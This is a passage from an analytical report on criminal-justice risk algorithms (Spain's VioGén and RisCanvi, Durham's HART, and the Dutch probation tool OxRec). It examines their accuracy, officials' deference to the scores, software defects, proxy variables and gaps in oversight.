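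VioGén 2.0 seems to have dropped the "negligible" risk level, which many women had taken to mean that they were not believed. El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) lists only four levels, from low to extreme. The ministry has also contracted a research centre at Miguel Hernández University in Elche to validate and recalibrate the formula. The centre's staff are from outside the ministry but work closely with it.

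The ministry also plans a larger change. It will drop indicators that no longer predict violence and add others, including attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy, digital abuse and threats to kill the children. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported in December 2026 that a caretaker government was still preparing the new protocol and would leave the next government to launch it. Meanwhile, the number of active cases has grown from about 69,000 in January 2022 to more than 100,000 four years later.

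The university centre's director, Fernando Miró, told El Español that the ministry had set one non-negotiable rule, that an algorithm may not decide alone. Officers can follow that rule even if they accept every score they see.

### Why officials might agree so often

Eticas is wrong to treat the 95 per cent figure as proof that VioGén is in practice an automated system, because some of the agreement would occur anyway. Singh and Castillo's results imply that RisCanvi flagged only about 8 per cent of the people released in 2019, so a validator who never flagged anyone would have agreed with it about 92 per cent of the time without reading a file. VioGén's rules also raise the figure, because an officer who thinks a level is too high but isn't allowed to lower it is counted as agreeing.

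Staff can also express disagreement before RisCanvi calculates the risk level, through the answers they enter. Pueyo told AlgorithmWatch that prison staff would not rate an illiterate Afghan prisoner and an Afghan industrial engineer the same, regardless of RisCanvi's result. If that judgement shapes their answers to the 43 items, as it did when Virginia's pretrial officers answered questions about work and drugs, the final level will already match their opinion.

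Lack of time may explain why police officers keep the automatic level. One police union said that in some places a single officer handles more than 100 victims, and Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the automatic level more when the pandemic increased their workload. Raising a level also creates more work. Moving a woman from low to medium, for example, halves the time until her next assessment and commits other officers to protecting her.

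Fear of blame fits RisCanvi better than VioGén. If a validator lowers a rating and the prisoner reoffends, the change is on file, whereas a wrong high rating that the validator leaves alone is much harder to detect. Lowering the rating may not even help the prisoner, since prosecutors have quoted the original score anyway. VioGén officers could not lower a level, so fear of being blamed for doing so cannot explain their decisions. Fear of a killing should make them raise levels more often, unless they expect that following the score will protect them if something goes wrong.

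Research by Portela and colleagues (2025), cited by Singh and Castillo, found that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. If RisCanvi's validators shared that tendency and judged each case independently, they should often change the tool's ratings, mostly upwards, because it flags so few people. Their near-total agreement with the tool therefore suggests that they defer to it, but the evidence is weak because people may judge differently in a study than at work.

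Singh and Castillo propose taking some of the burden off staff by running many equally accurate formulas and giving each prisoner the lowest rating any of them produces, which they describe as a built-in appeal. This method would be less lenient overall than the present RisCanvi. It would miss 31 per cent of reoffenders instead of 84 per cent, but wrongly flag 28 per cent of prisoners who do not reoffend instead of 5 per cent.

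Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the computer's. This simpler change would show how much officials defer, because the ministry could count how often officers changed their risk level after seeing the score, and in which direction. The Dane County trial allowed this kind of comparison, but Spain has published only how often officials agree with the score after seeing it.

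### Why American judges depart more often

Even with the printout, the Dane County judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, roughly five times the Spanish rate. Part of the gap arises because the American figure compares a recommended decision with an actual one, which can depend on more than risk, while the Spanish figures compare one risk level with another, which leaves less room to disagree.

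The procedures also differ in ways that probably matter, although this is inference. The judge did not help to produce the score, whereas Spanish officials supplied the answers used to calculate theirs and may see the result as partly their own. Lawyers could give the judge reasons to depart from the score, while most women answer VioGén's questions without a lawyer. One woman, Luz, told The Star that police repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell them everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme.

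Canadian prison staff depart from the Custody Rating Scale for about a quarter of newly admitted men, so being a judge does not fully explain why some officials depart from scores more often than others. These staff do a job similar to that of the Catalan staff, but they choose a security level, which involves its own practical considerations, and they can raise or lower it. Officials seem to depart from a score more readily when they are making their own decision than when they are checking a number they helped produce.

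## HART in Durham: a police tool and the cost of overseeing it

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, tried something close to what Agudo suggests for Spain. While it tested its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), custody officers recorded their own forecast for each suspect without seeing HART's. The two forecasts often differed, but HART was only slightly more accurate than the officers. By the time the press reported that result, the force had dropped the tool, citing the work needed to keep it up to date and properly overseen.

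### Three labels and 509 votes

After an arrest in England and Wales, a custody officer decides whether to charge the suspect, release them or offer an alternative to prosecution. Durham's alternative was Checkpoint, a programme meant to stop people reoffending. The Law Gazette explains that the force wanted to keep Checkpoint for people in the middle of the risk range, because those who would not reoffend anyway did not need it and offering a second chance to a future murderer would be a disaster.

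HART labelled suspects by the offending it predicted over the next two years. "High" meant a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence; "moderate" meant only less serious offending; and "low" meant none. Fair Trials, which campaigns to ban such tools, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that a moderate label made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint and a high label ruled it out.

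Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, describes how HART reached a label:

1. The force and a University of Cambridge statistician, Geoffrey Barnes, collected about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, with each suspect's record over the next two years.
2. The computer built 509 decision trees, each from a random selection of cases and of the 34 predictors.
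3. For a new suspect, every tree cast one vote for high, moderate or low.
4. The label with the most votes became the forecast.

The label could hide a close vote. One man got 198 votes for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so HART rated him low risk. Five months later, police arrested him for arson with intent to endanger life and for wounding. Urwin counts this as one of the tool's worst errors, although a court found the man not guilty. None of the three such errors she describes led to a conviction. Three cases are too few to judge the rest by, but they show that HART predicted arrests, which are not the same as crimes.

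Most of the predictors concerned criminal history. Others included age, gender and the number of police intelligence reports about the person, regardless of their reliability. HART used only Durham's own records. It rated another man low risk by 454 votes because it had no history for him, although national databases held a caution, a drink-driving conviction and six entries about domestic abuse and drugs. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) gives this gap as a reason why HART could only advise officers. The gap is also a good reason for an officer to override a rating, provided the officer has time to search the other databases.

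### How accurate were HART and the officers?

Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013, which Barnes had not used to build it. The shares below come from her results:

| HART's forecast | Share of cases | Serious offence within two years | Less serious offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Moderate | 51% | 10% | 64% | 27% |
| Low | 31% | 2% | 19% | 79% |

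Overall, 62.8 per cent of the forecasts were correct. Calling everyone moderate would have been correct 48 per cent of the time.

ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* gave a more flattering account, reporting that HART was right about 98 per cent of low-risk suspects and 88 per cent of high-risk ones. Those figures seem to count a low forecast as right unless the person committed a serious offence, and a high forecast as right if the person committed any offence. By HART's own definitions, the figures were 79 and 34 per cent.

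Oswald and colleagues call this an independent validation, but only the data were independent. Urwin worked for Durham Constabulary, and Barnes supervised her thesis. Urwin does report the tool's failures in detail.

Urwin also compared HART with custody officers in 888 cases from autumn 2016. The officers avoided the extremes, rating 64 per cent of suspects "moderate" and only 6 per cent "high", while HART rated 15 per cent high. Where HART forecast high risk, the officers agreed in about one case in ten. Across all three labels, the officers and HART agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent expected by chance, given how often each used each label. Agreement was far below the 95 per cent in Spain, and these officers clearly held views of their own. The test could not show whether they would have kept those views after seeing the score.

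The more important comparison, between HART's forecasts and the officers' own, was not reported until 2022. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) gives Barnes's preliminary results for people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent. The gap was wider for low-risk forecasts, where HART was right 78.8 per cent of the time and the officers 66.5 per cent.

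HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time. Someone guessing among its three labels would be right only about a third of the time, so Fair Trials' comparison to flipping a coin is unfair. The comparison with the officers is more damaging, since they came within two percentage points of HART's accuracy without using it.

### Who decided which mistakes to tolerate

Durham wanted HART above all to avoid rating someone low risk who then committed a serious offence, even if that meant more errors overall. Barnes and the force could build in this priority because a random forest lets its builders give some errors more weight than others. Its developers called an underestimate of risk a "dangerous" error and an overestimate a "cautious" one. In the 2013 data, HART made 2.26 cautious errors for every dangerous one.

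HART forecast high risk in about 2,750 cases, and in about 1,820 of them the suspect was not later arrested for a serious offence. If the tool had been in live use, each of those suspects could have lost the chance to join Checkpoint and been prosecuted instead.

In return, Urwin says, the force could be 98 per cent sure that the worst outcome would not happen, because only 108 people with a low forecast went on to a recorded serious offence. But about 726 others who did so had a moderate forecast, which meant they could be considered for Checkpoint. If the force most wanted to avoid giving a second chance to someone who then committed a rape or a murder, it had put the most weight on the wrong error. Officers could still have refused many of these people a place, because of the offence or for other reasons, but HART's label would have given them no warning.

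According to Urwin, "the organisation" decides how to weight the errors and which predictors to use. In Durham that was the police force, with its chief constable ultimately responsible. Kent and colleagues want such assumptions made explicit and open to scrutiny. Durham did this better than many buyers of commercial tools, because Urwin explained the weighting and published the resulting errors. But she does not describe any outside body with the power to change the weighting. A custody officer couldn't change it either, and a suspect who wanted it changed would first have had to learn that HART existed.

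The force's approach has some merit, because the formula made Durham's preference between errors visible. Officers who forecast risk unaided also trade one error against another, but nobody can inspect how they weigh them. Urwin suspects that officers chose "moderate" so often because they feared being wrong in either direction.

### The dispute over postcodes

Two of the 34 predictors came from the suspect's home postcode. One was the first part of the postcode, and the other was a code from Mosaic, a marketing dataset the force bought from the data company Experian. Mosaic sorts households into 66 types. *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), an exposé by the privacy group Big Brother Watch, listed "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth" among them. Fair Trials quotes a description of another type, low-income workers, as "heavy TV viewers".

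According to the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, Experian replied that it drew the information largely from surveys and public data and tried to avoid stereotypes. The force would still have been judging suspects partly by their neighbours, even if the descriptions had been polite. Durham's arrestees were 97 per cent white, so the postcode data probably reflected poverty more than race.

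In a passage that Fair Trials quotes, HART's developers warned that using postcodes could create a feedback loop. If police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they make more arrests there, and a later version of the tool learns from those arrests. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reports that the developers also told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a postcode had "no direct impact on the result", because HART combined it with all the other predictors. This defence is weak because a factor that works only in combination with others can still move someone from moderate to high risk, and in a close vote a small effect would be enough.

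The force did respond. According to a draft paper from September 2017, quoted in *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, the force aimed to remove one of the two postcode predictors when it refreshed the model. Big Brother Watch (2019) later learned through a freedom of information request that Durham had dropped the Mosaic data less than three weeks after the exposé. An outside group got a predictor removed without any formal power, but only because it happened to investigate, and it learned that it had succeeded only after a long dispute over access to information.

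### The ALGO-CARE checklist

Oswald and colleagues drew on HART to write ALGO-CARE, a list of questions for any police force considering a risk algorithm. Urwin and Barnes were two of the four authors, so the checklist benefits from inside experience but is not an independent assessment of HART.

| Heading | Main questions for the force |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the decision, and what other human judgement feeds into it? |
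| Lawful | What policing purpose justifies the tool? Is any intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate? Did the force obtain the data lawfully? |
| Granularity | Is the output detailed enough for its purpose? Are the data sound, and how often do they need refreshing? What justifies extra caution about false negatives? |
| Ownership | Who owns the algorithm and the data? Can the force inspect and change the code? Does the contract restrict evaluation? |
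| Challengeable | Who audits the tool after launch, and how do people learn that it played a part in their case? |
| Accuracy | Can the force validate the tool periodically? Can it justify the error rates and their consequences? |
| Responsible | Is the tool fair, transparent, accountable and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can the force show how each factor affects the score, and call on an expert to explain it? |

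HART does well under some of these headings and badly under others. Officers still made the decisions, and the force tested the tool's accuracy. But Fair Trials says it is unclear whether people ever learned that an algorithm had influenced their charges, or whether they could appeal. HART was also hard to explain. Oswald and colleagues count more than 4.2 million decision points, which the force could have published but which would take enormous effort to understand. As with COMPAS, a defence lawyer could find out which facts HART considered, but not how much each counted.

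The checklist is more demanding than the Wisconsin court's five cautions because it is aimed at the organisation that can fix the problems. Its weakness is that the force assesses itself. Under "Accuracy", for example, a force must ask whether the errors are an acceptable risk, but the checklist sets no maximum, and nothing happens if the answer is no.

### Testing a tool before its benefit is known

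A public body that interferes with someone's rights generally has to show that the interference is proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies it. The benefit of a new algorithm is unknown until someone has tried it. Oswald and colleagues therefore propose "experimental" proportionality, which would let police use an unproven tool, but only under controlled conditions and for a limited time. They suggest that some decisions should be off limits to such tools, such as those that may affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

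That exclusion is hard to apply. A strict reading could rule out VioGén, because police protection for women who report violence affects their right to life. It could also rule out HART, which was meant to identify people who might kill.

Durham's trial was right to have officers make their forecasts blind and to compare both sets of forecasts with what happened, as Barnes did. But because the forecasts covered two years, the experiment could not be short. The last suspects in his study entered custody in October 2017, so he could not know their outcomes until October 2019. Meanwhile, the force went on assessing people. A stricter trial would set an end date and a required improvement over officers in advance. Without that requirement, people can call a gain of 1.6 percentage points a success or a failure depending on whether they like the tool.

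### Why Durham stopped

Sources disagree about when Durham used HART. Kent and colleagues give 2018 to 2021. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* says researchers installed it in mid-2016, but officers could not see its forecasts at first, so 2018 may be when it began to inform decisions. Thompson reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020, while Fair Trials has figures running to 2021.

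Those figures, which Fair Trials obtained under freedom of information law, show that HART assessed 12,200 people more than 22,000 times, with 3,292 high-risk results. Fair Trials infers that the people rated high risk were probably charged rather than offered Checkpoint. Some of the assessments date from the period when officers could not see the result, so HART cannot have affected all the decisions that followed. The force has not released how many people it charged or diverted after an assessment, so nobody outside it can tell how much difference HART made.

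In all three accounts, the force said it stopped using HART because of the resources needed to "constantly refine and refresh the model" so that it met ethical and legal standards of oversight. Fair Trials points out that police usually promote such tools as a way to save money.

The cost was predictable, since Urwin wrote in 2016 that any savings had to be weighed against the expense of monitoring and refreshing the model. Her test showed why the model would need refreshing. HART was trained on arrests up to 2012, and recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham then rose. Among people who went on to commit a serious offence, the share HART had rated high risk fell from 73 per cent in the data used to build it to 53 per cent in the next year's cases. Some drop is normal with new data, but a force that wants to correct it has to clean new records, rebuild the model and validate it again.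 A full test on current suspects then takes another two years.

The Monument Trust, a charity, had funded HART's development. Upkeep is harder to fund this way because it never ends, and Kent and colleagues note that police forces often have few or no staff who can monitor or retrain a model. HART's small advantage over custody officers may also have counted against it, since even modest oversight can cost more than a small improvement is worth, although the force did not give this as a reason.

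Durham was right to stop using HART if it could not pay for the checks. The cheaper course would have been to keep using the tool and let the checks lapse, and few people would have noticed. Canada's prison service took much the same course with its Custody Rating Scale.

### Review from outside the force

Durham's checklist relied on the force to question itself, but a force can also put its projects before outsiders. Kent and colleagues mention data ethics committees as one kind of oversight body. The best-known British example is in the West Midlands, where the police and crime commissioner and the police force set one up in 2019 under Marion Oswald, ALGO-CARE's lead author. The committee examines the force's data projects and advises the chief constable, who makes the decision. It publishes its advice, so a chief constable who ignores it has to do so in public. In 2020 the committee declined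 to support further work on a tool for predicting serious violence, after a coding error was found to have made the tool look far more accurate than it was.

Publication matters because national rules do little to require it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) notes that police forces do not have to follow the government's standard for publishing records of their algorithms. As of 2025, forces had published only two such records. National police guidance issued that year tells forces to check for racial disparities but gives little advice on how.

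Jorgensen and colleagues also held a workshop on what reviewers should accept. Fifteen police officers and staff, eleven community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in mixed groups. They were open to most of the uses under certain conditions. But all four groups that rated predicting an individual's future offending called it an unacceptable risk. No other use was rated that severely by every group that assessed it. Three groups were willing to allow predictions of who might become a victim, under rigorous checks, and two were against it.

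The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of a police programme on racial disparities, so the participants were probably more alert to bias than most officers or citizens. Still, half of them worked for the police, and the participants objected to the idea of predicting reoffending rather than to how a force might do it, so better validation or fresher data would not have won them over. ALGO-CARE includes the question of whether an algorithm is justified at all, but a force may already have spent money on one before considering it. Jorgensen and colleagues would involve the affected communities earlier, while the tool is still only an idea and the force can easily drop it.

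## OxRec in the Netherlands: errors unnoticed for seven years

Durham's police gave up their tool because they lacked the resources to keep checking it. The Dutch probation services began using a risk score called OxRec in 2018. It gave wrong results from the start, but the services hardly checked it. The errors came to light in 2025, when the country's justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, investigated an algorithm for the first time. It published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, in February 2026, and the services stopped using OxRec the day the report came out.

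### How a score reached the judge

Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands: Reclassering Nederland, a branch of the Salvation Army, and a service for people with addictions. They advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, including on which conditions, such as treatment, might prevent a new offence. Civil servants acknowledged in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that this advice influences both the sentence and whether a suspect stays in custody before trial.

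A probation officer first interviews the person and works through the RISC, a structured questionnaire. It covers nine areas: offending history, housing, daily activities, finances, relationships, social network, substance use, psychological and social functioning, and attitude. The officer then enters 13 facts into OxRec, among them age, sex, length of detention, income and drug misuse. OxRec returns the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one and two years, with a label for each:

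| Predicted outcome | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | Below 30% | 30–50% | Above 50% |
| Violent offence | Below 10% | 10–30% | Above 30% |

Finally, the officer gives an overall judgement, which may follow OxRec or depart from it with reasons. Officers had to run the tool, and in 2023 and 2024 they did so about 43,500 times a year (rounded to 44,000 in press reports). The software copied the percentage and label into the officer's report, so prosecutors and judges saw them too. The inspectorate found OxRec scores in 97 published rulings, all of which cited the prediction of general reoffending, which turned out to have the larger errors.

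The services had good reason to want a score, because probation officers often never learn whether the people they assessed reoffended and so have little chance to learn from their mistakes. OxRec was supposed to let them check their own view against data on similar people. But after 2018 nobody regularly compared OxRec's predictions with what people went on to do, so the services could not learn from the tool's mistakes either.

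### Three defects in the software

Researchers at the University of Oxford had published OxRec's formula, including the weight of every factor. The inspectors compared it with the code in the probation services' own software and found three defects, all there since 2018:

1. The software had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. This made the predicted risk too low for detained people and too high for everyone else.
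2. It treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained.
3. In the prediction of general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The second defect cancelled out the first for people with a short detention. The software wrongly classed someone detained for four months as non-detained, but because the two formulas were swapped, it then applied the correct formula for detained people. Correcting only the swap would have created a new error for everyone with a short detention.

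According to the inspectorate's appendix, OxRec is a Cox regression, a model of how quickly an event happens, so the effect of the error in the drug weight can be calculated. Each factor in such a model multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the factor's weight. Drug misuse should have multiplied the rate by 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67, so the rate it calculated for people who misused drugs was about 5.7 per cent too low.

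The percentage on the officer's screen changed by less than that. In a standard Cox model, someone with a correct risk of 51 per cent would have received 49 per cent, and someone with a correct risk of 20 per cent would have received 19 per cent. The Dutch version includes an extra adjustment that may alter these figures slightly. The typing error mattered mostly to people near a cut-off, because a drop from 51 to 49 per cent also changes the label from high to medium.

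### How testing could have found them

Finding these defects required software verification, which means checking that a program calculates the intended formula. The services had commissioned a validation before launching OxRec, but a study of how well a formula predicts cannot reveal mistakes programmers make when building it into another system.

Because the formula was public, a tester could easily have checked the software by working out a few cases by hand and comparing the results. That would have exposed the wrong drug weight. A rougher test would have missed it because drug misuse still raised the score, though by too little. To catch the swap, the tester would have needed to include at least one detained and one non-detained person. The three defects also show why testers should repeat the whole set of cases after every repair, as the inspectorate recommends.

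OxRec's weights were public, unlike those of COMPAS, but for seven years nobody with access to the software compared the published weights with the code. Defence lawyers could not easily have done so, because they saw only their own client's result.

### What the 21 per cent means

To estimate the damage, the inspectors created every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the published formula and once the way the probation software did.

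| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Label too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Label too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, the label was wrong for about 21 per cent of combinations, and some predictions were off by more than 15 percentage points. The errors were smaller for violent offences because the two formulas the software had swapped differ less there.

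Two press reports gave higher figures than the inspectorate's 21 per cent, which they seem to have rounded up. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) put the errors at about a quarter of the services' advice. Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, a repost of a story by the broadcaster NOS, put them at "almost a quarter" of cases. Both reports left out the lower figure for violence.

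The more serious problem is that the 21 per cent is a share of simulated profiles, not of real cases. The simulation counted every combination once, so a rare profile, such as a married woman with a high income and a long sentence for violence, weighed as much as a very common one. The true share of wrong labels was higher than 21 per cent if the errors were concentrated among common profiles, and lower if they were concentrated among rare ones. Taking 21 per cent of 43,500 to conclude that about 9,000 people a year got the wrong label would therefore be a mistake.

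The figure also includes more than the three software defects. The Dutch version left out two of the original OxRec's factors, severe mental illness and migration background. The services had no data on severe mental illness when they tested OxRec, so the software scored everyone as not having it. It gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose data the developers had used.

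The inspectors counted both omissions as errors. This is fair for mental illness, where the software underestimated the risk of people with psychosis. It is less convincing for migration background, which the services had dropped because using it would have violated the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination. The simulation therefore partly measured how far OxRec departed from a version the services could not lawfully have used. The inspectorate says they should have removed the factor by retraining the model on the remaining ones, since all the weights depend on one another. That is right, but it means nobody knows how many labels would differ under a lawful and properly built OxRec.

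### A Swedish model for Dutch suspects

OxRec would have been unreliable even with correct software. Its weights came from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners released by the end of 2009, but the Dutch services also applied them to people who had never been in prison or had not yet been convicted. The Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 factors differently. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children.

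The validation before the launch covered 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in the Swedish study, and OxRec considerably overestimated reoffending. The developers responded by lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same factor. That corrects the overall average, but if the tool had overestimated the risk for one kind of person and underestimated it for another, both errors would remain, and the underestimate would get worse.

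The developers ran this validation at the services' request. Its lead author, Seena Fazel, also co-wrote Kent and colleagues' review of police tools. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the study openly reported the drop in accuracy. The model was not validated again, although by 2025 the services had seven years of their own data they could have used to test or retrain it.

The inspectorate found no software defects in three other tools that the services use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences: STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. Only STATIC-99R had a Dutch validation, which used data from 1995 to 2002 and which the services had not commissioned. The tools' labels can also mislead officers who use both STATIC-99R and OxRec. On STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6 per cent chance of reoffending, whereas on OxRec it starts at 30 per cent for violence and 50 per cent for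 any offence. STATIC-99R does not give officers a percentage that would show them the difference.

### What officers heard about their own judgement

Human oversight was formally in place, since officers could depart from OxRec's score and the training material described it as a support that did not replace their judgement. But an internal training podcast told officers that OxRec was reliable and that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. An officer who believed this would have no good reason to overrule the score. ANP's news agency report, *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans*, also highlighted the coin comparison.

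The podcast also suggested that when OxRec rates someone low and the officer thinks medium, the officer should check whether the percentage is only a point or two from the next label and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. OxRec was far too imprecise for this. The wrong drug weight alone could shift a score by one or two points, and the average error in general reoffending was around five.

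The software increased the pressure to agree by showing the result and immediately asking for the officer's final judgement. The inspectorate warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Five officers interviewed by the inspectors said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, meant less thinking and explaining, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could depart from the score.

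In 2023 and 2024 the final judgement matched OxRec in 78 per cent of cases, well below the 95 per cent that officials report in Spain, so Dutch officers were not simply copying the result. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence on the final judgement, and that for violence OxRec had the most. They did not consider OxRec decisive. Officers look at much the same facts that OxRec uses, so some of this apparent influence may be agreement that would have occurred anyway.

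Officers had practically no way to spot the swapped formulas from a single case, because the screen did not show how much each factor had contributed. An officer who knew that the factor for severe mental illness was missing could have raised the rating of a client with psychosis and given that as the reason. But one of the 13 questions asked about psychological problems, so an officer could easily have assumed that the score already covered psychosis. A sentence of explanation would have allowed officers to correct for this omission. The inspectorate found that training did not explain OxRec well enough for officers to recognise when it was unreliable.

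### The warning in 2020

OxRec also used a score for the person's neighbourhood. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that this could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The services replied that they did not ask about ethnicity. The minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by social and economic status. Neither reply addressed his argument that a neighbourhood can stand in for ethnicity even when nobody records ethnicity.

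The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has published standards for risk profiling since 2021. It treats both neighbourhood and income level, another OxRec factor, as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An organisation may use such factors only if it shows that they make the tool substantially better, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. It also has to keep monitoring quality.

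The services had not tested how well OxRec worked without the two factors. In their reply to van Dijck, which Fazel co-wrote, they had argued that the neighbourhood score hardly mattered because it changed the result by 0 to 2 points on average. The inspectorate reasoned that if the score makes so little difference, it probably does not make OxRec substantially better either. Even a small effect can also move someone across a cut-off, as with HART's postcode factor in Durham.

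The inspectorate concluded that the current use of both factors was unlawful. The government, however, accepts that ignoring such factors could make predictions less realistic, in answers to a member of parliament published as *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). The services will remove them only if further research shows that the distinction is unjustified. That research should have come first, because the institute's standards required the services to justify using the factors.

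### Nobody in charge

No single person or committee was responsible for OxRec. Knowledge of algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, staff advised on maintenance case by case, and the three boards made the final decisions. There was no schedule for validating or updating the tools, no standard test for discrimination, and too little software testing to catch the defects. In the NOS story reposted by Waarmaarraar, Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate said the services lacked the expertise to use such systems responsibly.

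European privacy law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data to predict behaviour. This is a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to limit those risks. The services had one for their advisory work as a whole, but it did not mention the algorithms. They had not prepared for the EU's AI Act either, because they did not consider OxRec an AI system. The inspectorate disputes that view.

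The pressure to use risk tools came partly from outside the services. Official advisory bodies had recommended the tools, and a government decree on conditional release mentions them. Independent researchers examined OxRec in 2020 (van Dijck) and 2021 (the Vrije Universiteit), but the inspectorate, which was responsible for supervising the services, began to look at algorithms only in 2025, after scandals over childcare benefits and student grants.

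### Seven months from warning to pause

In July 2025, before its report came out, the inspectorate told the three boards about its first findings and the risks of OxRec. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool until 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, officers would have run it about 25,000 more times in the seven months between July and February.

State Secretary Van Bruggen defended the delay in written answers to another member of parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). He wrote that the pause affected the daily work of many officers, who needed new working arrangements, and that stopping earlier would not have been responsible. The delay is understandable for a tool built into every report, but the services could have warned judges and prosecutors in the meantime that the scores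 were under investigation. The published documents mention coordination with the courts about the pause, but no earlier warning.

The inspectorate itself was hesitant. It called it "logical" to repair all the defects as soon as possible or suspend OxRec if that took too long. It then added that it had not studied the effects of a suspension, and that the services expected them to be very damaging. Its five formal recommendations ask the services to:

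- set up proper management of their algorithms
- validate the tools regularly and retrain those like OxRec
- verify the software, including after changes
- comply with the existing legal standards
- report on progress every six months.

The services accepted all five. Jessica Westerik of Reclassering Nederland called the findings "confronting and valuable" in ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. The response was quick compared with Canada, where auditors raised the same problem with security ratings for years. The services apparently found it hard to dismiss an outside body's report that described three specific defects.

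During the pause, officers use the RISC and their own judgement, and a colleague may review the result. The podcast had compared this judgement to a coin toss, but the government now considers it good enough, with some review, for every report to the courts. The podcast probably understated officers' ability, since custody officers in Durham forecast almost as accurately as HART.

### What the files cannot show

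State Secretary Rutte, Van Bruggen's predecessor, wrote in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that it is impossible to establish afterwards how many people got the wrong advice because of the errors. He argued that probation advice always rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct. Van Bruggen repeated this when Struijs asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of OxRec. When Coenradie asked about proven cases of unjustly heavier punishment, Van Bruggen answered that there were none. This offers little reassurance, since by the government's own account nobody could prove such a case.

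The services could find out more than Rutte's letter suggests, although he was right that a file cannot show what an officer would have concluded from a correct score. The inspectorate points out that the services could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018, which implies that officers' answers are still on record. The services were also able to calculate how often final judgements matched the score, so they must have kept both. They could therefore recalculate the scores of real people, find those whose label was wrong, and identify the cases in which the officer agreed with it. This would replace the simulated 21 per cent with a real count, though information on severe mental illness would still be missing. Lawyers could then review the cases of people still in custody or under supervision.

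What the files lack is the officer's opinion before the score appeared. The instructions told officers to form their own estimate and set it beside OxRec's, but the software asked for a judgement only after showing the result. Two extra entries would have made the effect of the score much easier to trace:

| Record in each file | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Officer's rating before seeing the score | How often officers and the tool disagree, and which of them proves more accurate |
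| Answers entered, score and software version | Whose score was wrong, once someone finds a defect |
| Officer's rating after seeing the score | How often the score changed the rating, and in which direction |
| Reason for changing or keeping the rating | Whether officers used facts that the formula omits |

An officer might rate a detained man high risk, see OxRec's wrong "medium" and change the rating to medium. If both of the officer's ratings were on file, the services could find his case in a search and reopen it. Under the old system, his file looks the same as that of a man the officer considered medium risk all along.

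Such records would have limits. An officer who expects to be compared with the tool may guess its answer and enter that first. A changed rating also does not prove that the advice changed, because officers consider the offence and the person's circumstances as well as the risk. The judge's reasons would be missing too, unless courts also recorded how they assessed the score. But the first rating takes little time to enter, and it might weaken anchoring, because the officer has to commit to a view before seeing the tool's score.

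### Whether OxRec will return

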